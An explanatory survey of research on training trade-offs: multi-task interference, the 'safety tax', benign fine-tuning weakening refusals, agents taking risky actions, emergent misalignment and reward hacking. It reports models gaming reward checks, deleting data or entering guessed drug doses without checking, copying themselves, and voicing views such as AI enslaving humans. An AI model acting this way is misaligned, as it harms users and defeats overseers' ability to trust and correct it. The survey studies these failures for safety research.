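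Li, Sen and colleagues tested whether the shared parts cause the damage by freezing them and fine-tuning only the rest of the model. In all nine cases they tried, across two of the models, performance on the second task was between 2.05% and 84.34% better than after ordinary fine-tuning. These gains are relative, so if ordinary fine-tuning cuts a translation score from 60 to 20, a gain of 84% raises it only to about 37.

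Freezing the shared parts provides stronger evidence than the correlation because it intervenes on them directly. However, freezing any large part of a model limits how much fine-tuning can change it. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen parts would show how much of the benefit comes from protecting the shared ones. Developers would also want to know how well the model still learned the new task, since the frozen parts were important to that task too.

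### Why developers train specialists separately

Many developers now train specialist models and distill them into one, although the mixed run took less compute in the 4-billion-weight comparison. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, both from 2025, used mixed reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation "entirely replaced" the mixed stage for DeepSeek's 2026 models, which have 284 billion and 1.6 trillion weights. The developers of Solar Open 2 distilled twelve specialists into one model. NVIDIA added the method to its training in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it used the method again for Super, the larger model, but not for Lightning.

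Some developers chose an alternative to mixed training because mixing had worked badly or seemed likely to. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) says it was difficult to get good results across several fields from one mixed run, even though the balance between fields could be tuned. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model small enough to run on a phone, warns that updates may compete in joint training and that training on one field after another may make the result depend on the order.

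Training specialists separately also has practical advantages. Teams can work on them at the same time, with different settings for each, and a failed run does not spoil the others. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one expert trained for reasoning and tool use and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation, which the developers could evaluate individually before combining them. These advantages would justify separate training even if the final scores were no better, so the popularity of distillation is weak evidence that mixing tasks harms large models.

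Distillation also brings back some of the problems it is supposed to avoid, because several teachers are still changing one set of weights. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, rescaled the feedback from each teacher and found that most of the improvement came from scaling down the instruction-following teacher's feedback. This is a form of task weighting, applied to teachers instead of losses. In the Nemotron 3.5 work, some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps of distillation and then declined. The student can also lose skills that no specialist covers. The Nemotron 3 Ultra developers countered this by using an earlier version of the student as one of its teachers, according to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026).

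### Beyond 4 billion weights

The closest comparison on a larger model favors distillation. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, trained a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion weights on mathematics, instructions and software engineering. They measured how much of each specialist's improvement the final model kept:

share kept = (final score − starting score) / (specialist's score − starting score)

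In software engineering, the starting model scored 35.8, the specialist 51.2 and the mixed model 48.8, so the mixed model kept 84% of the specialist's improvement (13.0 of 15.4 points). Averaged over the three kinds of task, distillation kept 93.7% of the improvement, mixed training 88.2%, task arithmetic 85.7% and training on one task after another 77.5%. Plain averaging kept 32.8%, and it also did poorly in the smaller model.

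Distillation's lead over mixed training is modest. The mixed model scored higher on two of the five tests, and the researchers who ran the comparison were proposing the distillation method. The model also uses only about 3 billion of its weights for any one token, so the step up from a model with 4 billion weights is smaller than its total size suggests. Ma, Wei and colleagues later used distillation for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion weights. The student matched or beat its teachers on five of seven tests and fell at most 2.2 points short on the others, but they did not publish a mixed-training run of that model for comparison.

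Tests on familiar tasks may also miss losses on other tasks. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on sets of mathematics problems and then gave it harder competition problems. Its score on these fell 15.7 points after mixed training and 11.2 points after distillation, although both methods raised its average on the easier tests. A stronger teacher alone did not prevent the loss, but when the researchers also drew a tenth of the training problems from a broader collection, the student beat its starting scores on every test.

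Mixed training can still outperform distillation. In a small arithmetic experiment by the same group, models learned two operations separately and then had to combine them. Distilled students stayed at around 80% to 90% accuracy, and a mixed model eventually overtook them. This is probably because a distilled student can only imitate its teachers, including their mistakes, whereas reinforcement learning checks each answer against the correct one.

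Tasks with checkable answers can share one set of weights with little loss in average score, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to larger models. It held at 4 billion weights and nearly held at 30 billion, and larger networks usually lose less performance from sharing, as Royer and colleagues found with images. The advantage in compute is less certain because it depends on how long each specialist trains and how long its answers are. The collapse in the reasoning check comes from a single 4-billion-weight model, so a developer choosing between the two methods at a larger scale would have to repeat that check.

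## Assistants trained to be both helpful and safe

An AI assistant should do what its users ask and avoid causing harm. Developers usually train both goals into the same weights, with different examples or rewards for each. Both goals apply to the same answer, so using separate networks would not remove a conflict between them. Training for one goal has often damaged the other, or skills unrelated to either.

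### Human preferences and the original text task

GPT-3 was trained to predict web text and often didn't do what its users wanted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned it into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. The contractors also ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict their rankings. It then used reinforcement learning with PPO to train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

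Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But training on preferences alone lowered scores on several standard language tests, a cost that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". Their remedy was to keep training on the original text-prediction task as well. Training raises

objective = average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ × average of [log π(z)]

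- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the assistant gives to that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the fine-tuned model gave to it before reinforcement learning. The logarithm penalises drift away from the earlier model. If an answer becomes four times as likely, the logarithm is 1.39, and with β = 0.02 the penalty is 0.028.
- z is a passage from GPT-3's original training text. The last term rewards the assistant for still predicting such passages well, and γ is the weight of this auxiliary task. A value of 27.8 worked for models of all sizes.

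The table gives scores for the 175-billion-weight models, with a few solved examples in each prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | Preferences only (γ = 0) | Preferences and original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Numerical questions about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

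Scores recovered less fully when the prompt contained no solved examples. On DROP, the score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and the text task raised it only to 15.2.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler fix on their smallest model: strengthening the penalty for drift. Even at 100 times the usual β, the lost scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell considerably. This is probably because the penalty acts only on answers to customers' prompts, while the text task gives the model practice at everything in its original data.

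InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3, but this did not always make it safer. OpenAI prioritised helpfulness during training, even when a request might lead to harm. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT had an average toxicity score of 0.196, compared with 0.233 for GPT-3. When told to be biased, it scored 0.400, compared with 0.285 for GPT-3.

### The safety tax

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, show interference in both directions. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) followed s1.1-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, through two stages of training. It first learned to reason, then learned from 1,000 safety examples to refuse harmful requests. One set of examples paired a short, fixed thought with a direct refusal, and another, SafeChain, contained long chains of thought.

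| Stage | Average on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After safety training with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training more than tripled the model's rate of harmful answers. Safety training on short refusals almost eliminated those answers, but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it.

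Safety training can reduce a model's reasoning accuracy without making it safer. Training LIMO32B, another reasoning model, on SafeChain cut its accuracy on a graduate-level science test from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. A third model lost only one percentage point on the same test. It had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and SafeChain's answers also came from a DeepSeek-R1 model, so Huang and colleagues suggest that a model loses less accuracy when the safety examples resemble its own writing.

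In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that idea on the 7-billion-weight version of s1.1. They asked the model to rewrite the safety examples in its own words, then trained it on the rewritten examples. Its average reasoning score before safety training was 57.8%.

| Safety examples | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, model's own wording | Safety, original wording | Safety, model's own wording |
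|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusals | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

For two of the three datasets, more than half of the drop in performance therefore came from how the training examples were worded rather than from an unavoidable conflict between reasoning and refusing. At least nine points of the drop remained in every case.

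Mixing in ordinary examples also helps, as it did for InstructGPT. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on answers by Claude, Anthropic's model, to reduce self-interested misbehavior such as copying itself to another computer. The training also lowered Qwen's science score. Mixing in generic questions with Qwen's own answers recovered most of the loss and preserved the new behavior, but using Claude's answers to the same questions didn't recover the score. When Qwen's own answers came only after the safety training, the science score recovered but the safe behavior eroded.

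### Harmless data that weakens refusals

That erosion is an example of a wider problem, in which later training on harmless data undoes earlier safety training. Researchers already knew that training on a few harmful examples could remove a model's refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that harmless data could weaken them too. Its tests on Llama-2-7b-Chat used Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions and answers, with 1,902 safety-related examples removed from Alpaca.

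The largest recent study, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), covers 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, most of them trained on 1,600 harmless examples. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. After training on general instructions or simple coding tasks, it complied with 34% to 59%, and with up to 84% when training changed all its weights. When asked for help robbing a bank, one version started planning the robbery. Training on school mathematics (GSM8K) or medical questions usually left refusals intact.

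Cao and colleagues then asked whether these models had stopped recognising harmful requests. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal features, on each original model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied these probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated the two kinds as well as before in all 138 models. A few tokens later, just before the answer begins, models whose refusals had weakened kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others. Less separation remained in models whose compliance had risen more.

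These models still carried the information that a request was harmful, but it led to refusal less often. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the path from recognising harm to refusing. The probe results are correlations, so they don't prove that the change just before the answer causes the compliance. The probes also separated harmful from harmless requests more cleanly than they would in practice, because the two kinds of request came from different collections. On requests from new sources, the models with weakened refusals kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer.

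The kind of data used for fine-tuning doesn't reliably predict whether a model will become less safe, so a developer can't assume that mathematics data is safe to train on. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B. In the larger study, the same model kept its refusals after training on GSM8K. Differences in the training settings or safety tests may explain the disagreement.

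### Agents that stayed cautious

An agent carries out tasks with software tools, so it can cause harm while doing what a well-meaning user asked. In one test, the user asks to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't give the amount. The safe response is to find out the right dose rather than refuse.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used 144 such tasks with simulated tools. Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. The experiment began with four models of 7 to 14 billion weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. These models had already received safety training from their developers, but they scored only about 1.4 to 1.7 for safety because they tended to act at the first opportunity. In the drug task, for example, Qwen guessed a dose and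 entered it in the patient's record.

Plaut trained each model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred attempt more likely relative to a rejected one. Some versions learned safety only, some helpfulness only, some one after the other in either order, and some a combined score. Half the tasks were for training and half for testing, and the model that scored the tests was never the one that had scored the training data. To measure how much safety survived later helpfulness training, Plaut used

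persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

If these three scores were 2.34, 1.50 and 2.50, respectively, persistence would be (2.34 − 1.50) / (2.50 − 1.50) = 84%, which was also the average in the experiment. When helpfulness training came first, later safety training erased nearly all of its effect, with persistence of 11% or 4% depending on how far training let the model drift.

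Several differences may explain why safety lasted here but not in the chat models:

- Safety meant checking before acting, which can also make an agent more helpful. Plaut suggests that safety training may have produced a model that was already close to a local optimum for helpfulness.
- The later stage used the same set of tasks and the same training method, while ordinary fine-tuning brings in new data that contain no examples of caution.
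- The helpfulness training may simply have been weak. Plaut doubts this but has not ruled it out.

There was still a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Across all the training schemes, changes in the two fell close to a downward-sloping line (R² = 0.77), and training on both at once followed the same trend. This is surprising because the training data included attempts by models that scored well on both. The combined training had fewer usable pairs of attempts, which may have held it back. The scoring may also exaggerate the trade-off a little, since guessing the dose earned 3 for helpfulness, while asking the user for it earned 2.

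### Six losses on the same tasks

A loss can protect earlier training even if its examples say nothing about safety. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six ways of fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and other models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct answer. DPO compares a preferred answer with a rejected one. ORPO does both:

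ORPO loss = ordinary loss − λ log σ(log p(preferred) − log p(rejected))

Here σ turns a number into a probability between 0 and 1. If both answers are equally likely, the λ term adds 0.69λ to the loss, and if the preferred answer is four times as likely, it adds 0.22λ. The other methods penalized drift from the original model, added a control label such as "safe" to the input, or used inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks for bad behavior in some training prompts so that the model will link that behavior to such requests.

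The researchers then tried five jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round refusals. With little training, the choice of loss hardly affected how often one well-known jailbreak worked. With more mathematics training, its success rate rose fastest with ordinary fine-tuning and DPO. At the largest training budget, the average jailbreak success rate was 8.7% with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting, but the ORPO model solved only 60.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 73.5% for the model trained with inoculation prompting.

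Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the loss becomes a major influence on safety as training continues. Their averages over all the attacks and training budgets support this only weakly. On mathematics, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 8.5%, better than every alternative except ORPO (6.8%), and the drift penalty was worst at 11.5%. On the other three subjects, all six methods scored between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping margins of error. Averaging over budgets may hide some differences that appear late in training, but it doesn't explain why the drift penalty did so badly.

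The data differed too, because DPO and ORPO also used unsafe answers as rejected examples. The fairest comparison is therefore between those two. ORPO had a clear lead only on mathematics, where DPO averaged 9.1%. On the other three subjects, their differences were within the margins of error. This is some evidence that the form of the loss matters, but not that any one loss is safer in general.

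### A rare danger in an average

All the objectives so far average over examples or episodes, which can be a problem when harm is rare. Imagine an agent that deletes old database tables. In 90% of episodes nothing depends on the tables, and in the other 10% another program still uses them. The agent can check first, which takes extra steps, or delete the tables immediately. Suppose the rewards are as follows.

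| Choice | Nothing depends on the tables (90%) | Something does (10%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete immediately | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.85 |
| Check first | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Training on the average favors deleting immediately, even though this destroys something in one episode out of ten. That would be the right choice if these rewards were all that mattered, but most database owners would accept a slightly slower agent to avoid an irreversible loss.

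In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the average with a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight:

value = −(1/κ) log(average of exp(−κ × reward))

With κ = 2, deleting immediately is worth −½ log(0.9e⁻² + 0.1e¹) = 0.47. Checking is still worth 0.80 because its reward never varies, so it is now the better choice. As κ approaches zero, an action's value approaches its average reward.

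A larger penalty for harm would also lower the average for deleting immediately. It works poorly with GRPO, a common training method that measures each reward against the average for a group of attempts at the same request, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The division cancels most of the increase. TAP keeps this rescaling, then calculates

advantage of episode i = 1 − G × exp(−κzᵢ) / (sum of exp(−κz) over the group)

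where z is the rescaled reward and G is the number of episodes. Suppose the agent checks in ten of 20 episodes and deletes immediately in the other ten, one of which ends in harm.

| Episodes | Reward | GRPO advantage of each | TAP advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 deleted immediately, no harm | 1.0 | +0.55 | +1.00 |
| 1 deleted immediately, harm | −0.5 | −4.15 | −18.93 |
| 10 checked first | 0.8 | −0.08 | +0.99 |

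Under GRPO, the ten immediate deletions have a total advantage of +0.78, so training makes deletion without checking more likely. Under TAP, their total is −9.94. Making the harmful episode's reward eight times worse would lower its GRPO advantage only from −4.15 to −4.34. That would make checking slightly favorable in this group, at +0.14 per episode. But about a third of such groups contain no harm (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35), and in those every check gets an advantage of −1.

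Dong and colleagues built SafeTask, a benchmark of 1,295 office and software jobs that have hidden dangers like this one, and trained three models on it. In the table, "harm" is the share of risky episodes in which the agent caused damage, and "completed" is the share of safe episodes in which it finished the job.

| Model | Harm before training | Harm after GRPO | Harm after TAP | Completed after GRPO | Completed after TAP |
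|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 66.5% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 81.6% | 98.9% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 56.9% | 99.5% | 94.8% |

Under GRPO, Qwen still caused harm in 94.3% of risky episodes even with a penalty eight times larger. On a second benchmark, on unauthorized actions, TAP eliminated Qwen's violations in the test, while GRPO raised them from 31.2% to 86.3%. On a set of retail tasks, harm fell from 51.2% to 3.1% with TAP.

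The results show that the change works when recklessness earns more reward on average. They don't show how often real rewards have this pattern, because the researchers set the rewards so that acting directly earned more on average. For two of the models, every SafeTask request also included the instruction to "do it with as few tool calls as possible". Even after TAP, all three models still caused harm in most risky episodes on SafeTask.

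Avoiding risk also means giving up some potential gains, and someone has to judge whether that is worthwhile. In a small test with historical US investment returns, GRPO learned to choose shares and earned an average of 12.2% a year. TAP chose short-term government debt almost every time and earned 3.3%.

### Measuring harm separately

A single success rate would have hidden the damage GRPO did on SafeTask, where about 12.4% of episodes are risky. If a risky episode counts as a success when the agent causes no harm, Qwen succeeded in about 85.8% of all episodes before training and 87.4% after GRPO. The overall score rose even though the agent lost almost all of its remaining caution. Reporting harm in risky episodes separately from completion in safe ones shows both changes, and also reveals when an agent avoids harm by doing nothing.

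Averaging two scores for the same attempt causes a similar problem. In Plaut's drug task, guessing the dose scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, an average of 2. A complete refusal typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, an average of 1.5, so guessing the dose ranks above leaving the record unchanged.

Even a separate safety score can mislead if it averages several tests. After training on R1-ACT, the model that Xie and colleagues studied averaged 98.4% on three safety tests but gave harmful answers to 40% of the questions in a fourth.

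Rare harm also becomes likely when people use an agent repeatedly. If 10% of runs are risky and the agent causes harm in all of them, the chance of at least one accident in 16 runs is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. Developers can measure this by giving an agent the same job many times. They also need to repeat the refusal tests after every round of fine-tuning, even on harmless data, because a better score on the new task doesn't show whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

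## Language models that learn a narrow bad habit and misbehave elsewhere

Fine-tuning adds a task to a language model whose weights already serve many others, so it can damage earlier behavior. For example, training on harmless examples can make an assistant less likely to refuse harmful requests. More surprisingly, a model trained on examples of one narrow kind of bad behavior may give harmful answers on subjects that don't appear in the examples, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

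### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. Every answer in the training data was code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests.

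The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, how to make money quickly, and what to do when bored. GPT-4o itself rated the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. Some answers asserted that AI should enslave humans, and one suggested that an unhappy wife have her husband killed. With the more recent GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%, while weaker models showed the effect much less. The questions were chosen to leave room for bad answers, so these rates don't estimate how often an ordinary user would see one.

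Betley and colleagues compared three kinds of fine-tuned model. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so practice at coding was not the cause. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they didn't volunteer harmful answers to ordinary questions. The insecure-code models did volunteer such answers but usually still refused openly harmful requests, so their broader misalignment is different from a loss of refusals.

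The most informative comparison used the same insecure code, but the user asked for the security flaws, for example to teach a security class. The model learned to produce the same answers but did not become similarly misaligned. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intention behind an answer, whether to help a teacher or to slip flaws into a customer's program, matters more than its content.

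In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later repeated the training with GPT-4.1 and reworded the eight questions to resemble the requests for class materials. The models gave misaligned answers to the reworded questions 7.1% of the time, compared with a rate near zero for the ordinary wording. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both wordings. GPT-4o reached only 0.3%. Stating a legitimate purpose greatly reduced the spread, but GPT-4.1 still learned some bad behavior that depended on the wording of the prompt.

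### Which models and examples produce the effect

Betley and colleagues also found the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a base model trained only to predict text, which suggests that the effect doesn't come from the way companies train their assistants. After fine-tuning on insecure code, this model answered every question with code, so the researchers put their questions inside a programming task. The base model gave more misaligned answers than the assistant version. The exact rates are uncertain, because harmful code in an answer can count either as the trained habit or as its spread to a new subject.

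Training on bad advice can also cause broad misalignment, so the effect is not limited to insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice in any of them, but not after training on good advice. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned.

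Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. The model became misaligned in several subjects, even though a reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written answer. They take this as a sign that the model already represents misbehavior in general, so a weak signal is enough to bring it out.

The effect is uneven across models. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), alignment scores fell after insecure-code training in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated the GPT-4o result on six benchmarks and tested models with 4 to 671 billion weights, training each one twice. Some became misaligned both times and others only once. Models that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more (a correlation of −0.60), though this may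 be because they are more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

### Why a general habit may be easier to learn

A model trained on examples of bad medical advice could lower its training loss by giving bad advice only about medicine or about everything. The examples don't distinguish between these solutions. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared them and found that the general solution is more stable and reaches a low loss with a smaller change to the weights, measured by the norm (length) of the vector of weight changes.

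An invented example with two adjustable weights shows how the smaller change can come about. Raising weight a by 1 makes answers on every subject worse by 1 unit. Raising weight b by 1 makes only medical answers worse, by 0.4 units:

change in medical answers = a + 0.4b
change in other answers = a

Suppose the training examples require a change of 2 in the medical answers. If only b changed, it would have to change by 5. Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and changes each in proportion to its effect, so b always changes 0.4 times as much as a. Training ends at a = 1.72 and b = 0.69, a combined change of length 1.86. Answers on other subjects get worse by 1.72, 86% as much as the medical ones.

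The example assumes that the general weight has the stronger effect. This is plausible for a language model, because a general distinction between good and bad advice helps predict many more kinds of text than one that applies only to medicine. Caruana's representation bias is a similar effect, in which training favors solutions that serve more than one task.

Stability concerns what happens when training continues. A penalty on change can force a model into the narrow solution. But *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Soligo and colleagues found that a little further training without the penalty makes the misalignment general again. In the two-weight example, any remaining error in the medical answers changes weight *a* 2.5 times as fast as weight *b*.

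In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also looked for narrow solutions. They repeatedly trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, varying how the step size changed during training. No run learned the advice as well as another run while being clearly better aligned on other subjects, and in most cases a lower training loss went with more misalignment. This fits the account of Soligo and colleagues, but a search that varies only the step size could easily miss a narrow solution.

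### Features and attention heads behind the spread

If one general change causes the misbehavior, researchers should be able to find it inside the model. Wang and colleagues looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's features for each token as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zeros. A person can often tell what an entry in the list represents by reading the texts that make it large.

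The researchers found which of the 2.1 million entries had grown most after training on bad advice and tested 1,000 of them by steering, which means adding a multiple of an entry's direction to the model's features, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Ten entries had the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", was active mainly on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm.

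Wang and colleagues attribute the spread of bad behavior to the many kinds of speaker, some of them malicious, that a model learns to imitate while learning to predict web text. In their account, fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice makes a malicious speaker's features more active, because this raises the probability of the training examples and so lowers the loss. The same features also make the speaker's other behavior more likely. The reasoning models trained on wrong answers sometimes wrote of taking on such a role, for instance a "bad boy persona".

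Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to those features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

Steering is stronger evidence than a correlation because researchers change the feature and observe the result. But it doesn't show how much of the ordinary effect of fine-tuning passes through that feature. Wang and colleagues found that different bad datasets activated different mixtures of features and led to different kinds of misbehavior. Models trained on insecure code, for instance, talked more about control and invading privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users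 harmful advice.

More recently, in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) examined attention heads, the separate units within each layer that carry information from one token to another. They trained three copies of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. They then copied each head's output from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's features in a direction associated with misaligned answers. Of the 368 heads they ranked, three of the top five were the same in all three models. Random choices would almost never agree on even one.

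The researchers then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model.

| Training advice | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads contribute to the misbehavior, but in the medical model more than half of it remained. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. All three datasets consisted of advice, so the shared heads might be specific to bad advice rather than to misbehavior in general.

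### Where the misbehavior appears

That last possibility is central to the criticism by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that the spread is ordinary generalisation, which one can predict from the model before fine-tuning. They recorded the original model's features for each training prompt and averaged them, then measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average:

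distance = 1 − cosine similarity

After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. It was close to zero before fine-tuning, so the closer prompts were not simply more provocative.

The correlation uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the network layer where it was strongest, so it overstates how well one can predict the response to a single prompt. Zhang and colleagues used features recorded before fine-tuning to predict alignment scores for individual questions and accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation, which partially supports the same idea.

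Li and colleagues also changed the form of the training data while keeping its content. For instance, they rewrote bad medical advice as programming exercises and insecure code as answers to someone seeking advice. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average as the advice versions. Form also affected the direction in which fine-tuning moved a model's features. In one model, the directions for bad medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model even increased its misbehavior. These results are good evidence against a single misalignment direction shared by every dataset.

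Li and colleagues point out that a model instructed to play an evil character misbehaves however much a prompt differs from the training data, whereas a fine-tuned model does not. A complete change of character therefore seems unlikely, but the difference is weaker evidence against personas of any kind. The features that Wang and colleagues found could become more active on prompts that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues similarly suggest that a model can learn "conditional personas".

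In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways prompts can be similar, in their subject and in the kind of work they ask for. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four kinds of work (advising, tutoring, criticising and summarising), and trained models on bad answers from one combination at a time. Misbehavior spread more easily between subjects than between kinds of work. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries. A safety test that varies only the subject could miss this pattern.

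### How quickly a misaligned model recovers

Wang and colleagues reported that the misalignment was easy to reverse. They took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on good health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned, but the model then wrote more insecure code than it did after training on secure code. If these results hold generally, a developer could repair a model with a small number of good examples on almost any subject.

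In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a reason to doubt such results. They trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and it stayed aligned even during the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and the risky advice could misalign the model again.

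This criticism concerns the repair more than the original effect, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. Their experiments also used mainly one dataset and a single model. Askin and colleagues found that good examples from almost any combination of subject and task brought misalignment close to zero, consistent with the earlier result. Repeating the quick repairs with good and bad answers of equal length would show whether the good advice or some superficial difference reduced the misalignment.

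### Models that learned to game their rewards

A developer is unlikely to fine-tune an assistant on 6,000 pieces of sabotaged code by accident. An assistant could more realistically learn a bad habit through reinforcement learning. When automatic checks decide whether a program earns a reward, a model may exploit a weakness in the checks to earn the reward without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

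In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied this using coding tasks from real training at Anthropic. Models that learned to exploit the checks on these tasks also became misaligned on unrelated tests. Later safety training on conversations fixed their behavior in chat but not in agent tasks. Dubiński and colleagues note that the Anthropic researchers call the remaining fault "context-dependent misalignment".

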